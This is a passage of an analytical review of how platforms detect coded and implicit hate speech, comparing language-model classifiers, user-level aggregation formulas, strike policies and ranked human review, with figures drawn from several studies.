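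The approach doesn't help with new coded expressions until someone has discovered and recorded them. Google's service also blocked some of Gemini's answers even after the researchers turned off the adjustable safety settings, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, declined some requests.

### Supplying background knowledge

Some hateful posts contain no code word but make sense only to readers who know about a particular event or person. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a joke about the Atlantic Ocean that alludes to the drowning of enslaved people without mentioning them. A classifier that doesn't connect the joke to that history labels it harmless.

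In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note for each post. They prompted it for neutral information about the people, events and implied meanings in the post, without mentioning hate speech. They then gave both the post and the note to a small classifier, whose macro-F1 on the Latent Hatred tweets rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

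The score depended on how the researchers added background to the post. Converting the post and the note into numbers separately and then joining the results gave the 0.75. Having Gemini rewrite the post to include the background gave 0.71, slightly lower than with no background. Looking up names in Wikipedia, an older way of adding knowledge, gave 0.70.

The notes helped more with misogynistic memes, raising macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. But Gemini scored 0.86 when the researchers asked it directly whether each meme was misogynistic. On the tweets, Gemini scored only 0.70 when asked directly, so there was more reason to use the notes there.

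Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from background notes in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. On tweets from the same collection, notes written by a version of Llama 2 raised their classifier's macro-F1 from 0.771 to 0.773. They got better results by replacing the classifier with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The newest embedding models are built from large language models and have absorbed much background knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned several of them on posts labelled as implicit hate or harmless.

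The best embedding model reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 on tweets from the collection it was trained on, only 1.1 points above the previous record. The gain was larger on unfamiliar data, where NV-Embed, trained on the tweets and tested on ToxiGen, reached 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. Perspective API missed most of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, which means that much of the hate it scored as harmless was recognisable from the text. This is good evidence that better classifiers can raise the scores of disguised hate.

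Transfer between datasets did not always improve so much, though. When the researchers trained NV-Embed on a different dataset, made up of Reddit and Twitter posts, and tested it on the Latent Hatred tweets, it reached 0.66, about the same as the best earlier method. The model also still relied on the name of the target, as older classifiers do. It gave a sentence calling Jews stupid a score of 0.69, but only 0.41 when "They" replaced the subject. The lower score is reasonable for an isolated sentence, since "they" could be anyone.

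Explaining every post with a large language model would be slow and expensive on a big platform. The system in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* therefore first sorts posts by the information a classifier needs. A small model handles posts with a plain meaning. For posts that allude to a person or event, a large language model (GPT-4 for English, DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese) first explains the allusion. For ambiguous posts, the language model infers the likely context using written rules, which the system revises during training. The system outperformed most earlier methods on four datasets and took less time per post than other methods based on large language models, although one rival method did better on a few measures.

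Inferring the context of an ambiguous post is less reliable than explaining an allusion, because the meaning of a comment like "Guess who gets the keys" depends on who wrote it, while the historical facts behind an allusion do not.

### Coded posts that aren't hateful

Firoozfar and colleagues measured how well models detect coded language, which is a different task from detecting hate. A classifier could decode every one of the Chinese reviews and find no hate. "Newspaper eat", for example, is a literal translation of two Chinese syllables that sound like a quick pronunciation of "not tasty". Reviewers use codes like this to hide complaints about a business from its owners and from translation software. The most frequent coded expression in the collection is a playful spelling of a common grammatical particle.

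Coded language also seems to be rare in ordinary text. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found it in only 19. With the full taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the coded English posts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If one post in a hundred were coded, then at the same rates the model would correctly flag about 8 posts in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 99, and some of the 8 coded posts would also be harmless.

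For these reasons, Firoozfar and colleagues advise against automatically removing posts because they contain coded language. They suggest using their method as a first step, after which a separate model or a human reviewer would judge the target, intent and possible harm. They have not tested this second step. Combining the two steps would also miss more hateful posts than either step alone. If the first step found 77% of hateful coded posts and the second recognised 80% of those, together they would catch only about 62%.

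A single model can also read a post and judge it in one step. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models used the researchers' definitions to classify German posts as antisemitic or not. The best two, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 32B, reached F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.81. These models are small enough for many organisations to run themselves. Because the scores cover antisemitic posts in general, they don't show how well the models classified coded ones.

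Wei and colleagues found that their models were more likely to mistake harmless posts for hate when given more detailed descriptions of the ways hate can be encoded. One such post used a Chinese internet abbreviation for laughter to joke about another user's signature. The abbreviation matched one of the described kinds of encoding, and the classifier labelled the joke as implicit hate.

Background notes caused similar mistakes. Brook and Markov counted 187 harmless tweets, 4.4% of their test set, that their classifier flagged only when it had the notes. One tweet warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement, would ruin a person's life. The note explained the movement's ideology, and the classifier mislabeled the warning as an expression of that ideology. The notes also led the classifier to miss 158 hateful tweets that it caught without them. Many were short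 and openly hostile, and adding a long neutral explanation apparently made the hostility harder to detect.

Even perfect decoding would not resolve disagreements over the definition of hate speech. The two annotators in the English study agreed closely on whether a post was coded, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). Whether a post is hateful depends more on whose rules apply, so a model can correctly identify the group a coded post refers to and still classify the post differently from the moderators.

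### Newer models and their scores

Developers have released stronger models since most of these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came after the GPT-5.4 that Firoozfar and colleagues tested, and GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are much older. The missed expressions and false alarms in this section therefore don't establish a limit for current systems. A stronger model may recognise more codes without help, which would make a taxonomy less useful, or it may make better use of the taxonomy. We can't tell which from the existing results, because the size of the gain depended so much on the model and the posts.

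A stronger model helps user-level aggregation only if its scores are also useful. Cheremetiev and colleagues note that large language models can be overconfident, giving extreme scores that don't reflect how often they are right. A conventional classifier might give a coded post it only partly recognizes a score of 0.4, which still adds to the user's average. An overconfident model that misses the code might give the same post 0.02. Such a model could catch more coded posts than the conventional classifier but leave less evidence of the ones it misses.

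## The case for judging users by all their posts

A single comment like "Guess who gets the keys" is ambiguous, but someone who posts similar comments every week is probably referring to a minority. Supporters of user-level aggregation therefore consider all of a user's posts together. Marzea and colleagues argue that several implicit posts by one user, or the user's links to hateful people, can reinforce a signal that is too weak in any one post. They see the main difficulty as deciding how many implicit posts should count as much as one explicit post.

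A calculation with invented numbers shows why the idea is plausible. In the example from the second section, five of every 100 people who posted the sentence about the keys meant it as an attack. Suppose those five are six times as likely as the other 95 to post another comment of the same kind. If a user posts two more such comments, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds that the user is hostile rise from 5:95 to 180:95, a probability of about 65%. A third raises the probability to 92%. The actual increase should be slower because the comments are not entirely independent evidence, since a tenant in a long dispute with a landlord might also write many of them.

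*Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018) notes that a user's history contains clues that a single post lacks, and that moderators often have to make decisions about accounts anyway. *Like Sheep Among Wolves*, published earlier that year, argues that hateful users are easier to classify than hateful content. It also found that hateful users on Twitter used fewer words associated with hate, violence and anger than normal users did, so counting hostile words would have been a poor way to find them. One drawback of judging whole accounts is that people who spread hate only occasionally may become harder to detect.

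Another argument is that hateful users have influence beyond their hateful posts. Goel, Sahnan and colleagues (2023), in *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion*, studied how posts spread on Reddit, Twitter and Gab. The most hateful users started 88% of the larger repost chains on Gab, 56% of those on Twitter, and over 70% of the larger comment threads on Reddit. On Twitter and Gab, their harmless posts tended to spread even further than their hateful ones, so removing only the hateful posts would leave much of their reach intact. However, the study classed users as highly hateful if they had at least five flagged posts, which also selects people who post a lot and so have more chances to start a long chain. Hatefulness had little to do with follower count or account age, but neither measures how much a person posts.

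### Counts, shares and averages

Researchers who judge users by counting posts use different thresholds. Goel and colleagues put users with two to four flagged posts in a middle group and those with one or none in the lowest. *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (2018) started from 1,863 users who had each written at least ten posts containing a hateful keyword, while *Hate begets Hate* (2019) required only two such posts for its starting list.

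Both keyword studies used the count as a first step. Both note that it misses people who share hate through images, and *Hate begets Hate* adds altered spellings and links, so they also used connections between users to look for more hateful users. The 2018 study excluded anyone with fewer than five posts from its final groups, because judging a person from a single post is difficult.

The number of hate words a user writes tends to rise with how much they write, so *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022) divides a user's hate words each day by all the words they write that day. The paper uses a separate word list for each Reddit community it studied, so it could include in-group terms that a general list would miss.

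Other studies summarise a user's scores without first deciding which posts are hateful. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić et al., 2025) examined what happened to Voat, a lightly moderated copy of Reddit, when users arrived after Reddit had banned their communities. It averaged each user's toxicity scores by month, then averaged across users so that prolific posters didn't dominate. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo et al., 2025) used the 75th percentile, the score that about three-quarters of a user's comments do not exceed, for 16,828 Reddit users affected by a wave of bans in 2020.

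The made-up user in the first section had two hateful posts that originally scored 0.93 and 0.62. The rewording lowers the user's 75th percentile score from 0.62 to 0.38, whereas a count of flagged posts falls to zero. Neither study used its measure to label individuals as hateful, so neither shows where a platform should set the user threshold.

Counts can also measure whether people change. In the Nigerian experiment, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, the main outcome was the number of posts per user with a hate score above 0.5. Over a 20-week campaign, users assigned to receive video messages posted 2.5% fewer such posts than the control group. Rewording a post to lower its score from 0.60 to 0.45 would reduce this count as much as not writing it. The results were similar under other definitions of hate, which makes it less likely that the choice of 0.5 produced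 the effect.

### Strikes and suspensions

Large platforms also track users across posts, but they count confirmed violations rather than scores. YouTube normally gives a warning for the first violation. The next violation brings a strike and a one-week ban on uploading, and a second strike within 90 days brings a two-week ban on posting. After a third strike in that period, YouTube may permanently remove the channel. Deleting the offending video doesn't remove the strike, and YouTube can remove a channel without warning for a single case of severe abuse.

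Facebook is slower to restrict people. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a user usually gets a warning after the first strike and longer restrictions as strikes accumulate. According to a copy of the rules published by GFMD, a network of organisations that support journalism, two to six strikes limit features such as posting in groups, and the seventh stops the user from creating any content for a day. Not every removal leads to a strike. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, it depends on how severe the content is, and when and in what context the user posted it.

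Meta relaxed its penalties in 2023, partly because it knew it sometimes removed posts by mistake. In *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), its vice president of content policy, wrote that the company wanted to avoid penalising people too heavily for a few minor violations and to act faster against persistent offenders. TikTok (2023) sets different limits for different offences, so it can ban an account after fewer strikes for promoting hateful ideologies than for low-harm spam. Its strikes expire after 90 days.

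These strike systems count a user's violations over a limited period, with some allowance for severity. They include only posts that moderators or classifiers have already found to break the rules, so a user who posts a hundred ambiguous comments gets no strikes if none are removed.

European law also requires platforms to consider repeated behaviour. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, obliges online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The suspension must last for a reasonable period and follow a warning. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), platforms must decide each case individually and consider at least four factors:

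- the number of manifestly illegal items the user posted in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- the gravity of the misuse, including the nature of the illegal content and its consequences
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

Using both the number and the share of a user's posts that are illegal corrects a weakness in each measure. Ten illegal posts are most of what a person wrote if they posted 12 times, but only a small fraction if they posted 10,000 times. The share alone would treat one illegal post out of ten like 100 out of 1,000. Intention is harder to include in a formula because a hate score measures only the text.

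Article 23 offers little help with coded language, though. Content is manifestly illegal only if a layperson can see that it is illegal without substantive analysis, and posts in a code that only insiders understand will rarely meet that test. Platforms can still suspend careful users under their own terms and conditions, but the article doesn't oblige them to.

### Three formulas for one user

Marzea and colleagues compared a simple count with two more elaborate ways of combining evidence. To see how they differ, consider a made-up user whose six posts score 0.55, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first reaches the post threshold of 0.5, but three others come close.

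**The fixed-threshold count.** This is the count rule from the first section:

Θ_F(u) = Σ C(t), over all posts t by user u

C(t) is 1 if θ(t) is at or above τT, and 0 otherwise. The made-up user gets 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. With a user threshold of 1, the rule flags the user for a single post at 0.55. The researchers consider flagging someone for one post too harsh in most cases. With a threshold of 3, the rule doesn't flag the user, and the three posts just below 0.5 add nothing to the total. The researchers tried thresholds from 1 to 100 and kept the one that worked best on data reserved for choosing it.

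**The relational formula.** This adds the people around the user:

Θ_R(u) = α · C_F(u) + β · (share of followers flagged) + γ · (share of followees flagged)

C_F(u) is 1 if the count rule flags the user and 0 if not. Followees are the accounts the user follows, and the same rule classifies them and the followers. The weights α, β and γ come from logistic regression, the method described in the first section, trained this time on users whom people have labelled as hateful or not hateful.

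Suppose the user threshold for the count is 3, so C_F(u) is 0. The count rule flags four of the user's ten followers and three of the five accounts the user follows. With the weights the researchers learned on Twitter (0.6, 0.8 and 1.5), the total is:

0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.22

A second user with many flagged posts but no flagged connections would get only 0.6. On Twitter, the accounts a person followed counted for more than the person's own posts. The weights from Gab (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1) reverse the order, giving the first user 0.10 and the second user 0.8. On Parler, a network popular with the American right, the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. A platform therefore can't safely use another platform's weights.

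**The distributional formula.** This uses all of the user's scores, including those below the post threshold. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and counts the posts in each:

Θ_D(u) = Σ wᵢ · σ(Bᵢ(u)), over bins i = 1 to 10

Bᵢ(u) is the number of the user's posts in bin i, and wᵢ is the weight the model learns for that bin. The softmax function, σ, turns the counts into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each count and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all ten bins.

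The made-up user has three posts scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 and one post in each of three other bins. Raising e to the number of posts in each bin and adding the results for all ten bins gives e³ + 3e + 6, or about 34.2, so the bin with three posts gets a share of 20.1 / 34.2 = 0.59. Each bin with one post gets 0.08, and each empty bin gets 0.03. The table groups the bins and applies invented weights.

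| Score range | Bins | Posts | Combined share | Weight per bin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.16 | −1 | −0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 1.00 | | 0.74 |

A user with six posts below 0.1 would get −0.96 with the same weights. This formula therefore separates the two users clearly, mostly because of posts that the count leaves out.

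Because of the softmax, the top four bins add 0.23 to the total even though this user has no posts in them. The softmax also exaggerates the fullest bin, which holds half of the user's posts but gets 59% of the weight. If the researchers applied it to raw counts, as the formula is written, the fullest bin would get almost all the weight for many users with hundreds of posts.

A variant the researchers call quantile-based divides the range between a user's lowest and highest scores into ten equal parts. It shows how the user's scores are spread across that range, but not how high they are, so a user whose scores run from 0.01 to 0.11 could look identical to one whose scores run from 0.05 to 0.55. The researchers tested this variant alone, with the ordinary bins, and with both the ordinary bins and the relational information.

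### Results on Twitter, Gab and Parler

The Twitter data came from May and June 2016 and covered only users who had written the triple parentheses. The Gab posts dated from August 2016 to January 2018. For Parler, the researchers collected new labels from 94 final-year data science students. Each student rated 50 accounts from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (extremely hateful), and three students rated each account. Their agreement was modest, with an average kappa of 0.36.

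The collections are huge, but the researchers could test the formulas only on users with labels. They also restricted the tests to the largest group of users connected to one another.

| | Twitter | Gab | Parler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 18 million | 22 million | 183 million |
| Users collected | 7,100 | 337,000 | 4.1 million |
| Labelled users in the tests | 532 | 982 | 881 |
| Share of these who are hateful | 26.1% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
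| Base classifier's F1 on posts | 0.545 | 0.299 | 0.713 |

Every formula used scores from a base classifier, a version of DistilBERT trained separately for each platform. The classifier performed badly on Gab, where only 21% of the posts it flagged were hateful and it missed 45% of the hateful ones.

The researchers trained and tested each formula in five rounds, each time training on four-fifths of the labelled users and testing on a different remaining fifth. The next table gives the average user-level F1 and the spread across the five rounds. For comparison, the first row gives the calculated F1 of a rule that flags everyone.

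| Method | Twitter | Gab | Parler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every user | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Fixed-threshold count | 0.633 ± 0.040 | 0.388 ± 0.061 | 0.412 ± 0.035 |
| Relational | 0.826 ± 0.046 | 0.414 ± 0.069 | 0.519 ± 0.056 |
| Bins | 0.817 ± 0.042 | 0.538 ± 0.024 | 0.362 ± 0.049 |
| Quantiles | 0.815 ± 0.053 | 0.532 ± 0.033 | 0.449 ± 0.025 |
| Bins plus quantiles | 0.815 ± 0.049 | 0.540 ± 0.029 | 0.450 ± 0.027 |
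| Combined model | 0.824 ± 0.046 | 0.537 ± 0.025 | 0.457 ± 0.023 |
| Best rival network method | 0.825 ± 0.025 | 0.447 ± 0.001 | 0.488 ± 0.013 |

Counting flagged posts, the usual practice, did much worse than the best formula on every platform. The gap was 0.19 on Twitter, 0.15 on Gab and 0.11 on Parler, each larger than the spread of either method. This is the study's strongest evidence that counting discards useful information.

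The results show much less clearly which formula should replace the count. On Twitter, all five alternatives are within 0.011 of one another, and a rival method that learns from the network scores about the same. Each Twitter test round included only about 28 hateful users, so missing one more would lower recall by almost four percentage points. On Parler, the relational formula's lead over the best rival method is 0.031, smaller than its own spread.

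The ranking of methods also changes between platforms. The relational formula was best on Parler but barely beat the count on Gab. Marzea and colleagues suggest that connections were less informative on Gab because its network is dense and almost random, which fits their small weights in the formula there. Bins alone did well on Gab but scored 0.362 on Parler, lower than flagging everyone. Only 28% of the Parler users they flagged were hateful, hardly more than the 25% expected from choosing users at random.

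Even the successful methods make many mistakes. Among 1,000 Gab users with the same share of hateful people, the count would find about 82 of the 245 hateful users and wrongly flag 94 others. Bins plus quantiles would find about 175 but wrongly flag 227. On Parler, the combined model found 87% of the hateful users, mainly because it flagged about 70% of all users. A platform that suspended everyone it flagged would punish far more innocent users than guilty ones.

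The researchers credit the move to the user level for the rise in F1 on Gab, from 0.299 for posts to more than 0.5 for users. Part of that rise comes from the data, because a high F1 is easier to reach when the thing being detected is common, and only 5% of the labelled Gab posts were hateful, compared with about a quarter of the users. A rule that flagged everything would score about 0.10 on the posts and 0.39 on the users. Hateful users are also not always easier to identify than hateful posts. On Parler, the classifier scored 0.713 on posts, and no formula exceeded 0.519 on users.

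One user whom annotators had labelled hateful in the Twitter data posted an antisemitic expression and a call for a purge of political opponents, but too few of the user's posts reached the threshold for the count to flag the account. The combined model used the user's connections as well, which raised the estimated probability that the user was hateful to just above 0.5. A model that used only the network also identified this user, but it gave most of the surrounding accounts a probability above 0.9.

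### Careful users in the tests

That user was not careful, since at least one of the posts was openly hateful. Marzea and colleagues did not evaluate careful users separately, so their results show overall performance on hateful users but not how many of those who stayed below the post threshold each formula found. The distributional formula could in principle find some, because it does not apply that threshold.

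A formula can have a high F1 and still miss every careful user. On Twitter, the relational formula had a recall of 88%, so it missed about 17 of the 139 hateful users. The best formula on Gab missed about 69 of 241, and the best on Parler missed about 106 of 222. These missed users could include every careful user in the data or almost none.

The Parler labels may also miss some careful users. The students judged each account from a selection of posts that included the 15 with the highest hate scores and only five chosen at random. If a user's coded posts scored lower than their harmless ones, the students might have seen too few coded posts to recognise the hostility. They would then have labelled the user as not hateful, and a formula that missed the user would have been counted as correct.

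Careful users are less likely to appear in data from Gab and Parler, because people there had few reasons to disguise what they wrote. Gab welcomed users whom other networks had suspended, and Parler's guidelines prohibited little beyond unlawful acts. A direct test would need users from a platform that removes hate speech. Annotators would label each user after reading a broad sample of their posts, and the test would report recall separately for users who never crossed the post threshold.

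## The case for ranking posts for human review

A classifier that is too inaccurate to identify hateful posts on its own may still be good enough to rank posts for human review. A platform can sort posts by score and have moderators read the highest-scoring ones first. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) argue that this method could already prevent most exposure to hate at an affordable price. They argue that hate stays online mainly because of how platforms spend their money.

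### Ranking instead of thresholding

Suppose a platform receives ten posts, four of them hateful, and sorts them by their made-up scores.

| Rank | Post | Score | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swearing at a referee | 0.81 | No |
| 2 | Open attack on a minority | 0.74 | Yes |
| 3 | Quotation of an insult, to condemn it | 0.66 | No |
| 4 | Reworded attack on the same minority | 0.44 | Yes |
| 5 | Argument about immigration policy | 0.35 | No |
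| 6 | Hint that women should fear a new mosque | 0.31 | Yes |
| 7 | Rude film review | 0.22 | No |
| 8 | "Guess who gets the keys", meant as an attack | 0.10 | Yes |
| 9 | Complaint about the weather | 0.06 | No |
| 10 | Recipe | 0.03 | No |

A post threshold of 0.5 flags the first three posts, only one of which is hateful. Lowering it to 0.3 catches three of the four hateful posts, but half of the flagged posts are harmless. No threshold gives a precision above 0.5, so a platform that deleted flagged posts automatically would delete at least as many harmless posts as hateful ones.

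Now suppose the moderators have time to read six posts. They read the top six, remove the three hateful ones and leave the other three up. Six posts chosen at random would contain 2.4 hateful ones on average. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but its false alarms now take up moderators' time instead of causing wrongful removals.

Ranking also makes it harder for careful users to evade review. The reworded attack stays below a threshold of 0.5 but ranks fourth in the list. How far down the list moderators get depends on the number of moderators and what everyone else is posting, which the writer can't easily find out. The comment about the keys still escapes review because it ranks eighth.

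Large platforms already rank posts for human review. Meta ranks them by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many of the ranked posts platforms should pay people to review.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022. They sampled 540,000 of them, covering eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's rules at the time. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which amounts to about 225,000 original tweets a day in those eight languages.

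Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% includes tweets that users deleted themselves, so it overstates how much Twitter removed. Twitter certainly removed 8.6% by suspending accounts. Allowing for other differences between tweets and their authors, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points.

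Hate may be harder to recognise than adult content, but that is probably not the main reason. Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* points out that moderators can usually identify adult content without knowing the local context, but often need that context to identify incitement between ethnic groups. Yet even obvious hate was no more likely to have disappeared from Twitter. About 20% of the tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were gone, compared with 21% of those that only one had.

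Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month into the five-month period, and the company then cut its moderation staff. The researchers attribute most of the lack of enforcement to the earlier moderation team, which had a month to act on these tweets but left even explicit calls for violence online.

### A poor judge that sorts well

None of the classifiers could have moderated tweets without human review. In every language, any threshold that caught most of the hate also flagged many harmless tweets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave a yes or no instead of a score, also found much of the hate but with very low precision. Many of the false positives were abusive tweets that didn't target a protected group. These made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

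But about half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. Suppose 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful. Moderators who read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in every 22 they read. Reading at random, they would find one in every 345. If the platform deleted all 3,200 automatically, it would remove about 3,055 tweets that weren't hateful.

Finding most hateful posts would take a lot of human review. *NaijaHate* (2024), an earlier study of Nigerian Twitter, found that people would have had to review 10% of all posts to find 76% of the hateful ones. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of part of the same Twitter data, reported that 10% of English-language tweets was 5.1 million a day.

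Perspective API produced the best ranking in all eight languages, but it is about to close. A smaller site that wanted to copy this method would need a replacement, though large platforms have their own classifiers.

### The price of reading the list

To estimate what more moderators would achieve, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue. They ranked each tweet by its hate score multiplied by a measure of early attention:

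S = θ(t) × log(1 + e)

Here e is the number of likes, replies, reposts and quotations in the first ten minutes. An open attack that scores 0.9 and gets one reaction has a combined score of 0.62. A coded post that scores 0.1 but gets 1,000 reactions has a combined score of 0.69, so it ranks slightly higher in the queue. Popularity can therefore bring a coded post to a moderator's attention, but harmless posts with the same score and as many reactions will rank just as high.

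Each simulated moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. Three moderators checked every tweet, so the team covered about 267 different tweets a day per moderator. The researchers took staff numbers from a report that X, formerly Twitter, published in late 2023, and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. With that many people, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing figures. The researchers measured exposure by reactions to hateful tweets because they had no data on views. The effect was close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

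Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $66 million a year. For all eight languages, the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue, largely because the classifiers rank Arabic and Turkish tweets badly. By comparison, the maximum fine under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act is 10% of global turnover.

These estimates could be too high or too low. With one moderator per tweet, reading 200 an hour, the English figure falls to 0.2%. On the other hand, the costs cover wages but not training or management. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review and remove it before anyone else reacts.

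Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no reaction in the first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all reactions, so a platform could prevent most exposure and still leave most hateful tweets online. Having moderators review 80% of the hateful English tweets, whether or not anyone had reacted to them, would cost 8.2% of revenue, about six times as much as targeting exposure.

A careful user with few followers benefits from this. If nobody reacts to a post in the first ten minutes, e is 0 and so is the combined score, however hateful the text. The measure counts such a post as harmless on the grounds that it has no audience, but people often read without reacting, and abuse aimed at one person can harm them even if nobody else reads it. Because no moderator opens these posts, the user gets no strikes for them and the platform learns nothing about the user.

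### Coded posts in the ranking

Coded and implied hate would tend to fall in the half of the hateful tweets that rank outside the top 3.2%. In the example of 100,000 tweets, that half is 145 of the remaining 96,800 tweets, or about one in 670. Tonneau and colleagues don't report how many of these tweets used a code, but in *HateDay* they found that annotators had disagreed more often about hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores than about hateful tweets in general. We would expect this pattern if many of those tweets were coded, though tweets can be ambiguous for other reasons. A better base classifier would rank some of these hateful tweets higher.

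Hateful tweets that no annotator recognised are a more serious problem for the argument, because the study counts them as harmless. The three annotators saw only the text of each tweet. If at least one of them called it hateful, the study's first author checked it, so one annotator who knew a code could get a tweet reviewed even if the other two missed it. In a set of 423 hateful tweets, 169 (40%) had originally been flagged by only one annotator. With so many caught by just one person, there are probably others that all three missed.

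Such omissions make the ranking look better than it is, because a hateful post that three native speakers failed to recognise will probably get a low score too. Suppose the labels cover only 80 of every 100 hateful tweets, and the other 20 use codes that none of the annotators knew. If the system misses those 20 and all the tweets get equal attention, preventing 80% of exposure to the labelled hate prevents only 64% of exposure to all of it. We don't know the real share, and we can't learn it from the study's data.

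Other research suggests that people miss codes easily. Kruk and colleagues asked paid online workers to choose the meaning of a dog whistle from a list, and the workers' F1 score was only 0.30. Unlike a moderator reading 100 assorted posts an hour, they knew they were looking for dog whistles. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, about 16% of the tweets with implicit hate needed a further decision after the annotators had voted, compared with 6% of those with explicit hate. Cultural and historical references caused the most disagreement. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because annotators who all miss a reference don't disagree about it.

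Specialists' lists also have gaps. A team at American University started with 46 antisemitic terms from a published glossary, and its trained researchers found 24 more on social media, according to The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026). Some of the added terms were open insults, but others were codes that a moderator relying on the glossary would not have known.

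### Reviewers who know the code

Supporters of human review can answer that platforms should hire people who have this knowledge. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, studied which readers recognise harmful algospeak. From 721,236 Reddit posts about climate change, they selected 13,780 that seemed especially likely to evade detection. They concluded that general readers can recognise euphemisms, but that noticing misused scientific jargon takes relevant expertise. They recommend educating users about euphemisms and using domain experts for jargon.

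This supports matching reviewers to the kind of coded language, but it is indirect evidence about hate speech because the posts were about climate change and a language model rated how harmful they were. The model's ratings did agree substantially with those of experts (a kappa of 0.73). The study doesn't show how often members of a minority would catch coded attacks on their group that ordinary moderators miss.

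In research on the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, seven people with knowledge of the conflict, including journalists and activists, spent four months labelling 340 posts from X. They found that knowing dialects and slang was essential for identifying harmful posts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. Iyer's *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (2025) reports that activists seemed better than others at spotting slurs against particular communities. Some participants noticed new dehumanising words that were missing from the rules they had to apply.

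Despite their expertise, the seven initially disagreed about 71% of the posts, and they still disagreed about 40% after discussing them. About half of the labels chosen by majority vote differed from those the group reached through discussion, and in some cases one person convinced everyone else. That matters for coded language, because a reviewer who is the only one to know a code will be outvoted but may persuade the others in a discussion. *The Gray Area* (2026) analysed five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities and found that volunteer moderators also disputed one case in seven.

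Discussion takes time that the cost estimates don't include. The participants in the Tigray study reviewed 55 posts a week and spent no more than an hour on them, partly to limit their distress. In the Twitter simulation, costs rise in proportion to reading time, so if experts reviewed 50 posts an hour instead of 100, preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 2.6% of revenue, excluding discussion. That is still well below the maximum British fine.

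Platforms would also have to send posts to reviewers who can understand them. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes automated routing to reviewers with suitable language skills and subject knowledge. But fifteen former moderators who had worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company told the Tigray researchers that they often handled languages or dialects they didn't know. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), an industry practitioner recalls a company assigning Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they couldn't understand. These personal accounts don't show how common such assignments are, but they fit the view that platforms could do much better with more money and care.

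Even expert reviewers can judge only the posts they receive, and a coded post with a low classifier score and few reactions stays low in the queue. User reports can bring in some of these posts. A platform could also give experts a random sample of low-scoring posts. At a rate of one hateful tweet in 670, an expert would need to read about 6,700 tweets to find ten, which would take 67 hours at 100 tweets an hour. That is far too slow for removing hate, but fast enough to measure how much the ranking misses and to discover codes that the original annotators did not know.

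## The case for restraint with coded and ambiguous speech

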